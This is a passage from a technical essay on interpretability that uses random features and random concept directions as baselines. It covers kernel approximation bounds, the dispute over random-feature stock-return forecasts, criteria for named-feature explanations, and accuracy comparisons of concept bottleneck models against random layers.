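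Sutherland and Schneider bound the difference for kernel ridge regression. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in any similarity, $\sigma_y$ the standard deviation of the labels (with an average of zero) and $\lambda_0 = \lambda/n$ the penalty per training example. Then each prediction differs from that of the exact kernel by at most

$$\frac{\lambda_0 + 1}{\lambda_0^2}\,\sigma_y\,\varepsilon ,$$

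and the predictions of the two people differ from each other by at most twice this. At $\lambda_0 = 1$ the factor in front is 2, but at $\lambda_0 = 0.1$ it is already 110. The guarantee is therefore useful only with a strong penalty or a very accurate approximation, though as a worst case it may overstate the real difference considerably.

What could anyone learn from the individual features of such a model? The fitted weight of feature $j$ is $\sum_i \alpha_i\varphi_j(x_i)$, so its contribution to the prediction for $x$ is

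$$\varphi_j(x)\sum_i \alpha_i\,\varphi_j(x_i).$$

No feature value exceeds $\sqrt{2/D}$ in absolute value, so each feature contributes at most $(2/D)\sum_i|\alpha_i|$ to a prediction. With 5,000 features, that is 0.04 per cent of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. If a language model wrote a phrase for every feature, the five features with the largest contributions would account for very little of a typical prediction. The other person's model would make nearly the same prediction, but its top five features would have different phrases.

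With a large enough penalty, redrawing the random features barely changes the coefficients $\alpha_i$ or each training example's contribution $\alpha_i k(x_i, x)$. One can therefore say which training examples a prediction resembles, regardless of the draw. The individual weights change with every draw, but together they produce the same function. The information about the task is in the fitted weights as a whole, and the sampling distribution determines which functions they can easily produce.

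The distribution can matter a great deal. In *Additive function approximation in the brain*, Harris (2019) studied random features that each receive only a few of the inputs, as neurons do in some brain areas. If each feature receives a single input, the readout can only form sums such as $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$. However many features it has, it can't represent the product $x_1x_2$ unless some features receive both inputs. When the target is a sum of this kind, the restriction lets the model learn it from fewer examples.

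### One neuron that random features miss

A *ReLU neuron*, about the simplest piece of a neural network, computes $\max(0, w^{\top}x + b)$, which is zero on one side of a boundary and rises linearly on the other. Yehudai and Shamir (2019) proved in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* that random features cannot efficiently approximate even one such neuron.

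The inputs in their theorem have $d$ entries drawn from a standard normal distribution. The features are drawn from a fixed distribution, and only the readout is fitted. The features can be almost any functions, including whole multilayer networks with random weights. For any such distribution, there is a ReLU neuron with a weight vector of norm $d^2$ that is hard to approximate. Reducing the average squared error to 1/50 requires either the number of features or the size of the readout weights to grow exponentially with $d$. If the features first apply a random matrix to the input, as ordinary networks do, this holds for every direction of the neuron's weight vector.

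Roughly, the random features are fixed before the target is known, and the number of directions in which the target's boundary could lie grows exponentially with the dimension. Gradient training avoids this problem by turning a feature towards the right direction. Earlier results show that it can learn a single ReLU neuron (usually one with $b = 0$).

Yehudai and Shamir aimed the theorem at a popular explanation of why large networks train well. In a sufficiently wide network, the inner weights may hardly move from their random starting values, so the network behaves like a readout on random features. (Autoencoder dictionaries that end up close to their starting values raise a similar question.) Yehudai and Shamir proved that this account does explain how networks learn low-degree polynomials, but the required width grows exponentially with the degree, and low-degree polynomials cannot approximate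 a steep ReLU neuron. Ghorbani and colleagues soon found that random features also fit high-degree polynomials poorly when inputs have many dimensions. Learned features therefore have the clearest advantage when the target changes sharply along a few directions that could not be known in advance.

These lower bounds concern random functions of the original inputs. A bird classifier with random directions applies them to the output of a network trained on millions of images, and the useful directions may already account for much of the variation in that output. The success of random features there does not imply that training was unnecessary.

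### Twelve months of stock returns

The most disputed application of random Fourier features is in finance. In 2024, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou used them to forecast the US stock market's return one month ahead. They turned 15 variables (14 standard economic predictors and the previous month's return) into as many as 12,000 random features, then fitted a linear model to only 12 months of data at a time. With a thousand features per observation, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and they chose the set with the smallest weights. An investment strategy based on these forecasts did well in later months, and its performance rose with the number of features, which they called the "virtue of complexity".

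If the model had really learned how the economy predicts returns from a single year of data, it would contradict most earlier experience with these variables. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that it learned nothing of the sort. With more features than observations, the forecast is always a weighted sum of the 12 returns in the training window,

$$\hat{r} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \omega_i\, r_i ,$$

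and the weights $\omega_i$ depend only on the predictors. For 12,000 random cosines and sines, they are approximately those of a Gaussian kernel, so a past month counts for more if its economic variables resemble the current ones. Most of these variables change slowly. The months that most resemble the present are therefore usually the most recent ones, and the forecast is high when recent returns were high. Investors call this a momentum strategy.

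A simplified case with two past months shows the effect. Suppose the predictors move by the same squared distance $s$ each month and successive moves are at right angles, as roughly happens when many predictors change independently. With the kernel in this study, $e^{-2\lVert x - y\rVert^2}$, the weight on last month's return is $e^{-2s}$ and the weight on the month before is exactly zero. If $s = 0.1$, the forecast is 0.82 times last month's return. If the predictors become more volatile and $s$ rises to 0.5, the forecast falls to 0.37 times last month's return. The strategy therefore takes smaller positions when the predictors are volatile, without having learned that this is profitable. In the real data, the weight is spread over several recent months, and Nagel closely imitated the investments by giving the past 12 returns linearly declining weights and dividing by the volatility of the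 predictors.

Two experiments support this reading. In the first, Nagel altered the returns so that good months tended to precede bad ones. A method that learned from the data would have reversed its bets, but this one placed the same positive weights on recent returns and lost money. In the second, he replaced the 15 variables with randomised versions that were just as persistent and volatile but had lost most of their information about returns. The strategy performed almost as well as before. The second experiment is a random baseline in the sense used for interpretability methods. The name "dividend–price ratio" suggests a judgement about whether shares are cheap, but the variable's main use in this model is to indicate how long ago each month was.

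Fallahgoul points out that the implementation rescales each feature by its variation within the 12 months, so the features no longer approximate a Gaussian kernel. In typical settings, the similarities are off by more than 40 per cent on average. This casts doubt on the exact form of Nagel's weights, but not on the argument that the forecast is a weighted sum of 12 returns. Fallahgoul also calculates that learning a relationship this complex from signals this weak would take more than 25 to 30 years of data. Buncic (2025) traces the benefit of complexity to the regression's missing constant term and to how the results of many random draws were combined.

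Random draws are not always interchangeable in this setting. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) uses 600 features on 12 observations and averages over several hundred draws to cancel the noise. At the very large numbers of features that Nagel studies, how the draws are combined has little effect, as expected from the kernel argument.

Malamud and Kelly (2025) reply in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of features, from effective complexity, which also depends on how strongly the fitting procedure restrains the weights.

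Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, take up the same distinction and draw the opposite conclusion. By their measure, a model with 1,000 features and a very large penalty has an effective complexity of about 1, because it can only output the average past return. When they added a constant term, which the original model lacked, neither the unpenalised nor the penalised model beat that average. They also found that the original model succeeded because its forecasts moved with the historical average, and that centring the features removed its forecasting power. In their own replacement test, models trained on real predictors did not significantly outperform models trained on randomly resampled ones.

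Nagel's explanation, momentum, is closely related to Guo and colleagues' explanation, the historical average, because an average over only 12 months is a simple momentum signal. The two replacement tests are the most direct evidence on what the economic variables contribute, and both suggest that the variables contribute very little beyond their timing and volatility.

### Random features that people can read

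A random cosine of 15 economic variables has no natural description, but some other random features do. The decision stumps in the kitchen-sinks experiments are one example. *Random Voronoi Networks* (Verma, Mateo-Bernardó and colleagues, 2026) proposes another, in which each feature compares the input with two training examples.

For training examples $x_i$ and $x_j$, the feature starts from the difference between two squared distances,

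$$h_{ij}(x) = \lVert x - x_j \rVert^2 - \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2 .$$

The term $\lVert x \rVert^2$ cancels, so $h_{ij}$ is linear in $x$ apart from a constant. The feature is $\max(0, -h_{ij}(x))$. It is zero if the input is at least as close to $x_i$ as to $x_j$, and otherwise it measures how much closer $x_j$ is in squared distance. For example, with $x_i = (0, 0)$ and $x_j = (2, 0)$, the input $(1.5, 0)$ has squared distances of 2.25 and 0.25, so the feature equals 2. In the basic version, only the choice of pairs is random. Other versions favour certain pairs, such as those that differ in few entries, but none uses the class labels.

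With all possible pairs and a suitable second layer, the network reproduces the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Verma and colleagues use only a subset of the pairs, as input to other models. On a benchmark of tabular data, this encoding ranked above random Fourier features and the other fixed encodings they tried. They caution that it can do worse in high dimensions, where distances are less informative.

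On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, a logistic regression on these features reached 91 per cent accuracy, which is modest for this dataset. Each class total is a weighted sum of feature values, as in the bird classifier, so we can find the feature that contributes most and display its two training images. Verma and colleagues report that the pair often includes an image of the same digit as the input. The description "closer to this 7 than to that 1" is correct by construction, so nobody has to guess it from examples that activate the feature.

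But a feature can be described correctly and still be interchangeable with others. A simpler version of these features records only which of the two training examples is closer to the input, as +1 or −1. Multiplying two inputs' values for each feature and averaging over the features approximates a kernel that measures how similarly the inputs rank all the training examples by distance. For 1,000 fixed inputs, about 3,800 randomly drawn pairs of training examples are enough to keep every kernel estimate within 0.1 of its true value with 99 per cent probability, regardless of the size of the training set. Another 3,800 pairs would give nearly the same similarities and, with a large enough penalty, nearly the same predictions, but the explanations would show different digits.

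## What names must add for a prediction to count as an explanation

Even a correct name, like those of the interchangeable digit pairs, does not by itself turn a prediction into an explanation. What more it has to do depends on what the explanation claims. An account that cites named features may be making any of four claims:

1. The features suffice to predict the output.
2. The representation contains the named property.
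3. The feature responds to what its name describes.
4. The model uses the feature in computing its output.

### A feature named "yellow belly"

Suppose a classifier must tell two species of bird apart in greyscale photographs. In both species, half the birds have yellow bellies and half have pale ones that look the same in greyscale. One species has a much longer bill. A feature that measures bill length separates the two species perfectly, but somebody has named it "yellow belly". The feature is enough to predict the species, but the representation contains no information about belly colour because the photographs contain none.

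If the network is given colour photographs, a probe can probably read belly colour from the representation, so the property is present, but the feature named after it still measures bill length. Saying that a representation contains a property is also a weak claim. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), the vectors that a language model computes for words in context contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. Processing the sentence cannot add information about the property, and it removes none if the sentence can still be recovered from the vectors.

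Next, suppose the feature does respond to yellow bellies. Let the network's total for a class be $3z_1 - z_2$, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, and let the feature be $z_1 + 3z_2$. Adding 1 to $z_1$ and 3 to $z_2$ moves the representation along the feature's direction but changes the total by $3 - 3 = 0$. The network therefore doesn't use the feature to compute this total, although a new readout fitted to the feature could still predict any species in which yellow bellies are common.

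A network may also rely heavily on a feature whose name is wrong, such as one named "yellow belly" that responds to sunlit leaves behind the bird. In a concept bottleneck model, the readout's only input is the concept scores, so the model certainly uses them, but they may not respond to what their names describe. For a sparse autoencoder latent, both the model's use of it and the accuracy of its name are in doubt.

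Philosophers separate the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal state that carries the information, from its *content*, what the state is about. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note that researchers use "feature" for both. In the bird example, the direction is the vehicle, and "yellow belly" is a claim about its content. What would make that claim true is disputed. The content might depend on the inputs that activate the direction, on its effects on the output, or on its relations to other vehicles.

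A latent's name can describe its direction without establishing when the latent is active. *VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) names each latent of a sparse autoencoder after the token whose input vector is nearest to the latent's direction, so the names are correct about geometry by construction. An extra training term pulls the directions towards the token vectors, and the autoencoder still reconstructs as well as a standard one. In most layers of GPT-2 small, about 90 per cent of the directions end up with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their token's vector. The evidence on when the latents are active comes from case studies, in which many of the names fit nearby words.

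Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt a stricter standard from Harding. A pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information, and if the pattern can misrepresent the property. One could test the last condition by copying the activity that signals a yellow belly into the model's processing of a white-bellied bird. The model should then become more likely to treat the bird as yellow-bellied. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops misrepresentation from the definition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. The copying experiment is useful under either definition because it tests the name and the model's use of the feature together.

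### Shuffling the names

If the names contribute to an explanation, shuffling them should make it worse. Shuffling doesn't change the predictions, so the test needs a score that depends on the names.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports such a test on neurons of GPT-2 XL, each with five descriptions. The score is the probability that a neuron is more active on a text written to fit the description than on a control text, so 0.5 is chance. The descriptions scored 0.65 on average, and the best of each neuron's five scored 0.85. With descriptions taken at random from other neurons, the average fell to 0.52 and the best-of-five score to 0.65. The original descriptions were clearly informative, but best-of-five scores should be compared with 0.65 rather than 0.5, because picking the best of five wrong descriptions already achieves 0.65.

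Passing this test doesn't make a feature special. A random direction also gives some photographs higher values than others, and anyone who looks at the highest-scoring ones may find a phrase that beats a shuffled phrase. Shuffling tests the names, while replacing the directions with random ones tests the features. The test can also fail for a harmless reason. If a dictionary contains fifty nearly identical latents for yellow plumage, exchanging their names does little damage even though every name was right. (Retraining a model on shuffled concept labels, as in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), is a different test, which looks for information beyond the named concepts.)

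The physicist David Deutsch has argued more generally that good explanations are hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, express this as a formula. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if it is a local maximum of

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity, so that small edits make the explanation fit worse or complicate it. Suppose we exchange two attribute names in the bird classifier. If the data are only the predicted species, neither term changes, and the names are as easy to vary as anything could be. If the data include which photographs give high scores, the exchange lowers the first term. Whether the names matter therefore depends on what the account is supposed to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that explanations from sparse autoencoders are often ad hoc. Latents with little effect on later computation are effectively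 free parameters, and researchers can enlarge the dictionary without much justification.

A fitted readout makes an explanation even easier to vary, because the readout can compensate for errors in the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, avoid this by fitting only a constant. They read each feature's effect from the explanation, add up the effects, and compare the sum with the model's output on new data. As a control, they shuffle the effects among the values of each feature, which keeps the sizes of the effects but assigns them to the wrong values.

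SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. A test that checks only the sum of these shares cannot detect invented explanations, because it would accept fabricated shares with the same sum. Testing the earlier "furry" and "wooden" explanation only by its total has the same weakness.

### Counting bits

An explanation should also be shorter than the thing it explains, or a reader might as well study the thing itself. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, measure length as the number of bits needed to send the explanation to someone else. If $L_0$ of $D$ features are active and each value takes $B$ bits, the length is at most about

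$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

The logarithm is the cost of identifying each active feature.

The same count works for the weights in a readout. Suppose an account of one bird species selects from 10,000 attributes and specifies each weight with 8 bits. It is meant to explain a linear classifier's weights for that species on a 512-dimensional representation, which take $512 \times 8 = 4{,}096$ bits. Identifying one attribute takes 13.3 bits, so an account with 10 active weights takes $10 \times 21.3 = 213$ bits, about a nineteenth as many as the classifier's weights. If all 10,000 weights are active, the account doesn't need to identify them, but the weights alone take 80,000 bits, nearly twenty times as many as the classifier's.

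These figures leave out the table that pairs each attribute with its direction, which would take 41 million bits at the same precision. Ayonrinde and colleagues count such a table only once, so it matters less as the number of explained cases grows. A reader who already has CLIP's text network doesn't need the table, because they can compute the directions from the phrases. Random directions take even fewer bits to specify, because a computer can regenerate all of them from one short seed number. A short account is therefore only better if it is also accurate, and one built from ten random directions usually is not. Exchanging the names does not change the 213-bit count.

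A sparser account can take more bits to encode. Suppose half of all birds have a yellow belly and half have a hooked bill, and the two properties are independent. If an autoencoder has one feature for each property, one feature is active on average, and recording whether each is on or off takes 1 bit, or 2 in total. The autoencoder could instead learn one feature for birds with both properties, one for birds with only the yellow belly and one for birds with only the hooked bill. On average, 0.75 of these three features are active, but encoding each separately takes 0.81 bits, or 2.43 in total. If the two properties always occurred together, a single combined feature would take fewer bits than two separate ones.

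Ayonrinde and colleagues found a similar balance on handwritten digits. Among autoencoders with equal reconstruction error, those that gave the shortest descriptions had features resembling pen strokes that many digits share. Sparser autoencoders had features resembling whole training digits, and denser ones had features resembling small fragments.

For an existing autoencoder on GPT-2, with 65 of 25,000 latents active and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the 768 entries of the representation. The comparison slightly favours the autoencoder, which loses 7 per cent of the variance. At the sparse extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. It would need one active latent and about 2,000 bits to identify it. (The paper gives 13,993 bits, which is what results from multiplying $B$ by $\log_2 D$ instead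 of adding them.)

A short explanation can still be useless. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, a zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the original file. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, the damaged versions scored better than the intact ones on complexity and sparseness, two common measures of simplicity.

### Repainting the belly

Williams and colleagues consider support for intervention a main virtue of mechanistic explanations. Someone who knows which parts produce an output, and how, should be able to predict what happens when a part changes.

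One way to intervene in the bird classifier is to set the score for "yellow belly" to zero, which lowers the species total by the original score times its weight. The account predicts this drop exactly, but it would do so even if the unit measured bill length, so the name adds nothing to the prediction.

We can also test a name by changing the photograph. If we repaint the belly white, the name "yellow belly" implies that the feature's score will fall, lowering the total. Had the unit been called "dagger beak", we would expect no change. The weights and scores alone do not support this prediction, and shuffling the names would spoil it. This makes the test the most informative of the three criteria for named features, and experimenters have begun to measure whether features have the effects that their names imply. One successful prediction is not conclusive, though, because a feature for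 anything yellow would also pass. We would have to repaint the leaves as well to tell the two apart.

An intervention that has little effect can also mislead. If two features both track belly colour and the network can rely on either, removing one may change very little even though the network uses belly colour. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes different senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. Here, each feature is associated with the species, but neither adds information once the other is known. Relevance to a model also differs from causal relevance in the world. Painting a live warbler's belly white would not change its species, though it might well change the classifier's answer.

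### Is there a true set of features?

Much of the work on sparse autoencoders makes most sense under what critics call the *strong feature hypothesis*, which holds that a network computes entirely with features stored as directions and that each feature has a single meaning people can understand. If it were true, a large enough catalogue of named features would completely describe the network. The weaker hypothesis, that networks store some understandable properties as directions, has much better support.

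Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries approach a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small and inserted latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of the inserted latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They then trained a second autoencoder on the latent directions of the first. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

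The sparsity penalty encourages latents that combine features. Three colours and three shapes need only six latents, with two active for each coloured shape. A larger dictionary can use nine latents, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a canonical set exists and advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

Williams and colleagues question whether we should expect a single correct decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which is the true level, and networks may likewise allow several decompositions for different purposes. Each should still be judged by how well it supports prediction and intervention. A random dictionary would therefore have to be as useful as a learned one, but missing the true features would not be enough to disqualify it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful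 about uniqueness and think description length secures it. But the shortest description depends on how much error one tolerates, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that an interpretation is always relative to a chosen precision.

Critics also doubt that every useful feature has a meaning that examples could reveal. A feature that counts how often a network has repeated some internal step could be essential to the computation, but the photographs that activate it would not show what it does. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly allows that some interpretable units correspond to properties of the system rather than to anything it represents.

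### Explanations without meaningful parts

If single features need not mean much, a faithful account of a model may not need to name them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can have knowledge without storing it as an explicit item. For example, a chess program may choose the better of two moves after a deep search without any single internal state that represents the reason. Similarly, Nagel's account of the stock-market model as a momentum strategy predicts what the model does when returns reverse, without assigning meaning to any of its 12,000 random features.

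Ayonrinde and colleagues object that people can only understand features one at a time. With 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs, so no one could hold in working memory an account in which each feature's meaning depends on the others. They require that the explanation of several features together be roughly the sum of the separate explanations. This is a good reason to prefer separable features where they exist, but it is not evidence that a network has them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish an account that reproduces a model's outputs from one whose intermediate steps match the model's own. Momentum has no step corresponding to an individual random cosine, so it fails the stricter standard, even though Nagel derived much of it from the model's algebra. A distributed account can be a good explanation of what a model computes, but it does not support a list of the five named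 features that contributed most.

Another objection to using untrained networks as a baseline is that descriptions of their latents can be correct. A network with random weights still performs a definite computation on structured input. If one of its latents is active only on the word "the", that description deserves a high interpretability score. Some of the scores that Heap and colleagues obtained without training may be justified in this way. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the purpose of interpretability is to explain how a network generalises from its training data, using the structure it has learned. A description that fits the trained and untrained networks equally well may be true of both, but it cannot explain why only the trained one can do the task.

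Some users do not need an explanation. Raskutti and colleagues recall the statistician Leo Breiman's distinction between two cultures, one that values predictive accuracy and one that tries to understand the structure behind it. A birdwatching app that identifies species reliably is useful even if its features are random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such a model to an oracle, which people may reasonably trust because of its record. The features need no names while people rely on that record. The names start to matter when a birdwatcher corrects the score for "yellow belly", or uses the app in a region where its record no longer applies and has to judge from the listed reasons whether to believe it.

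## Image classifiers with random words or random directions in place of concepts

Yan and colleagues wanted to shorten the lists of attributes that language models write for image classifiers, and used random words as a control. Each random phrase consisted of one to five words drawn from the entire English vocabulary. On the bird photographs, using a version of CLIP with 512-dimensional representations, 512 random phrases performed as well as GPT-3's attributes. Cutting the random set to 256 reduced performance only slightly, but with 64, the random phrases did far worse.

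They also tried relevant but repetitive phrases, each made of one to three random colours followed by "wings". A large set of these did worse than random words, which is unsurprising because wing colour alone cannot separate 200 species. As the sets shrank, the wing phrases overtook the random words, so relevance helped only when there were few phrases.

Yan and colleagues conjecture that the text vectors of random phrases are nearly perpendicular to each other. On this account, projecting a representation onto 512 perpendicular directions in a 512-dimensional space loses no information, whereas projecting it onto phrases about wings does, because their vectors are similar. But any 512 linearly independent directions preserve a linear classifier exactly, and even the wing phrases could meet that condition. A readout on nearly parallel directions needs very large weights, which training may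 never reach, so the angles affect how easily training finds a good readout rather than whether one exists.

This may be why the result is less robust than it first appears. Wang and Paschke used the same version of CLIP on the same birds with 400 phrases. Random phrases reached 52.2 per cent, phrases chosen from a language model's list 65.1 per cent, and a linear classifier on the representation itself 71.7 per cent. The two teams used different batch sizes and stopping rules, and a readout on nearly parallel directions is probably sensitive to these. On ImageNet, where Wang and Paschke's phrases outnumbered the dimensions, random phrases reached 72.8 per cent and chosen ones 72.9 per cent.

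### Thirty-two chosen attributes

Yan and colleagues concluded that a model should use few attributes and choose them well. Their method first trains a small number of free vectors to classify the images, with a penalty that keeps them close to the distribution of real text vectors. It then replaces each vector with the nearest unused attribute in GPT-3's list and fits a new readout to the resulting scores.

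With 32 attributes for all 200 species, this reached 60.3 per cent. Drawing 32 attributes at random from the same list gave 40.6 per cent. With eight attributes, the figures were 31.7 and 7.0 per cent.

Both sets came from GPT-3, so the difference measures how much it helps to choose attributes using the species labels, not how much the text's meaning helps. The source of the list mattered little. When GPT-3 wrote attributes for the ImageNet classes instead of the 200 species, the search still found 32 that reached 60.4 per cent. ImageNet includes dozens of kinds of bird, however, so many of those attributes would suit a bird. Measuring the contribution of meaning would require running the same search over random phrases.

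### Five concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues object that such a short list may omit concepts that some classes need. The readout is also dense, so every class depends on every attribute. They propose limiting the number of concepts per class instead. If $C$ is the number of classes and $w_{ij}$ the weight of concept $j$ for class $i$, the *number of effective concepts* is

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}[w_{ij} \neq 0],$$

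the average number of non-zero weights per class. A readout for 200 species with 1,000 non-zero weights has an NEC of 5.

The procedure for reaching a target NEC starts with a penalty so strong that almost all weights are zero, then relaxes it in steps. It keeps the readout whose NEC is closest to the target and deletes that readout's smallest weights until the NEC matches. An NEC of 5 is small enough for a person to check every concept behind a decision.

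They compared five kinds of concept layer on CLIP's ResNet-50 network. The first was random and never trained, with 512 to 4,096 directions depending on the dataset. The second came from Yan and colleagues' attribute search. The third, LaBo, selects attributes from a language model's list and scores them with CLIP. The fourth, Label-free CBM, trains its concept scores to match CLIP's. The fifth, their own VLG-CBM, runs an object detector over the training images, discards any attribute the detector never finds, and trains the layer on the detections. The table gives each one's percentage accuracy at an NEC of 5.

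| Concept layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.55 | 29.52 | 18.04 | 25.37 |
| Attribute search | 53.72 | 14.64 | 3.77 | 3.63 |
| LaBo | 78.69 | 44.82 | 24.27 | 41.97 |
| Label-free CBM | 84.05 | 56.52 | 52.88 | 31.35 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55 | 65.73 | 59.74 | 60.38 |

With a limit of five concepts per class, the random layer trails VLG-CBM by 21 points on CIFAR-10 and by almost 42 on ImageNet. Its accuracy improves as the limit rises. Averaged over six limits from 5 to 30, it reaches 77.45 per cent on CIFAR-10, while VLG-CBM stays at about 88.6. VLG-CBM therefore achieves nearly its best accuracy with five concepts per class, but the random layer needs more.

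The attribute search did worse than random directions on all four datasets. Its readout is dense, so at an NEC of 5 it has only five attributes for all 200 species together, a setting it was not designed for. NEC measures the length of the explanation for one class, not the size of the vocabulary. The search's 32-attribute model has an NEC of 32, but a user has to learn only 32 phrases, while a model with five concepts per species can use several hundred in total.

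Many published explanations list the five concepts that contributed most but leave the rest of the readout unrestricted. Srivastava and colleagues tested this practice on the birds by keeping the five largest weights for each species and setting the others to zero. The predicted species changed for 49.2 per cent of the photographs with label-free CBM, 81.4 per cent with LaBo and 98.3 per cent with the attribute search. It changed for 0.12 per cent with VLG-CBM, but its readout already averaged only five weights per species, so there was little to remove.

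The three large figures are a serious problem for top-five lists, though they don't measure exactly what such a list omits. The test ranks concepts by weight, whereas an explanation of one photograph ranks them by weight times score. Also, no one refit the remaining weights after the deletion. Still, a model that changes its answer for half of the photographs was relying heavily on concepts that its users would never have seen.

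### A random layer that beats a published method

The results changed when Srivastava and colleagues replaced CLIP's network with a ResNet-18 trained to recognise the bird species. At an NEC of 5, VLG-CBM reached 75.79 per cent, the random layer 68.91 and label-free CBM 53.51. Even with looser limits included, label-free CBM averaged 69.1 per cent over the six limits, against 73.4 for random directions.

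The random layer had 512 directions in both experiments, yet it gained more than 43 points from the change of network. On ImageNet, its accuracy rose from 18.0 per cent with CLIP's network to 41.5 per cent with one trained on ImageNet. Training a network on a set of classes makes those classes easy to separate in its representations. The readout can then tell them apart using only a few projections per class, selected from hundreds of random ones.

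An accuracy at a fixed NEC is therefore difficult to interpret without a random baseline on the same network. Compared with that baseline, 53.51 per cent suggests that the concept layer discarded information about the species, although it would look like good evidence for the learned concepts if compared with the 25 per cent that random directions reach on CLIP's network. One plausible reason for the loss is that label-free CBM fits its directions to CLIP's scores for each phrase, which may have little to do with the distinctions the bird network has learned.

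Beating the random layer doesn't show that the names are right either. Schmalwasser and colleagues ran their test on VLG-CBM with synthetic images, replacing the fitted readout with the true rule from concepts to classes. Accuracy fell from practically 100 per cent to 4 per cent, close to the 2.8 per cent expected from guessing among the 36 classes. They attribute the failure to the object detector, which had been trained on natural photographs and often missed the concepts in drawings on a white background. Random names can also pass a strict NEC limit, as the next section describes.

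### Equal numbers of random and learned directions

Schmalwasser and colleagues also updated the comparison with random directions. They studied post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which add a concept layer on top of a trained, frozen image network. For the baseline, they drew the entries of each direction from a normal distribution, scaled the direction to length one, and trained only the linear readout.

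The random layers were compared with concept layers trained in the usual ways, on a separate collection of annotated images or on labels from CLIP or an object detector. The concept names came from existing annotations, a public knowledge graph and GPT-3.5. With the same number of directions, the learned layers were only slightly more accurate than the random ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the bird images and the synthetic shapes.

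Schmalwasser and colleagues included VLG-CBM in their tests, and on CIFAR-10 they used a CLIP ResNet-50, as Srivastava and colleagues had. They found only a marginal lead, whereas Srivastava and colleagues had found one of 21 points. Schmalwasser and colleagues matched the total number of directions and penalised large weights, but they did not limit each class to five concepts. The two results are compatible if the main advantage of learned directions is that a class needs fewer of them. A readout that is allowed to combine dozens of random directions can make up for most of the difference, and a comparison of accuracy alone will then not show it.

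### A tree of smaller decisions

Limiting the number of weights is one way to make random directions less useful. Wang and Paschke's Concept Flow Models do this by splitting classification into steps. The method averages the CLIP representations of each class, repeatedly merges the most similar classes into groups, and prunes the resulting tree. A language model names the groups. Each branching point has its own concepts and small readout, which gives a probability for each branch.

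A photograph of a cat might first go to "animal" rather than "vehicle", then to "domesticated", and finally to "cat". The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, apart from a learned correction. If those probabilities were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, "cat" would get about 0.65 before the correction. Concepts from other branches have no direct weight in this decision. In an ordinary flat model, by contrast, the main concepts for one cat included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors".

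A flat model needs only 64 random phrases to reach about 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a tree with four branching points reached 76.0 per cent with the same number. The gap narrows as phrases are added. The tree reached 86.3 per cent with 128 phrases and 90.4 per cent with 512, about two points behind the flat model.

Much of this resistance comes from dividing the phrases among the tree's branching points. With 64 phrases in total, each branching point gets an average of 16. A flat model with 16 random phrases scored 72 per cent in one set of runs and 77 per cent in another, close to the tree's 76 per cent. When Wang and Paschke gave every branching point 64 phrases of its own, the tree's accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. Splitting 60 phrases among more branching points lowered accuracy from 88.4 per cent with one branching point to 54.1 per cent with nine.

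The better argument for the tree is that it stays accurate when meaningful concepts are divided up. With 60 meaningful concepts in total and about seven per class, it reached 91.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, while LaBo reached 90.9 per cent with about 58 per class. When a penalty restricted both designs to an NEC of 5, the tree reached 90.7 per cent and a flat model with meaningful concepts reached 85.9 per cent.

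Wang and Paschke summarise such comparisons as the relative gain in accuracy from replacing random concepts with meaningful ones,

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with meaningful concepts} - \text{accuracy with random concepts}}{\text{accuracy with random concepts}} .$$

On CIFAR-10, the gain is 19.8 per cent for the tree and 1.9 per cent for LaBo, the flat model. Almost all of the difference comes from the random baseline, which is 76.5 per cent for the tree and 89.2 per cent for LaBo. With meaningful concepts, the two models are less than a point apart. A designer could therefore raise the gain just by making a model worse at using random phrases.

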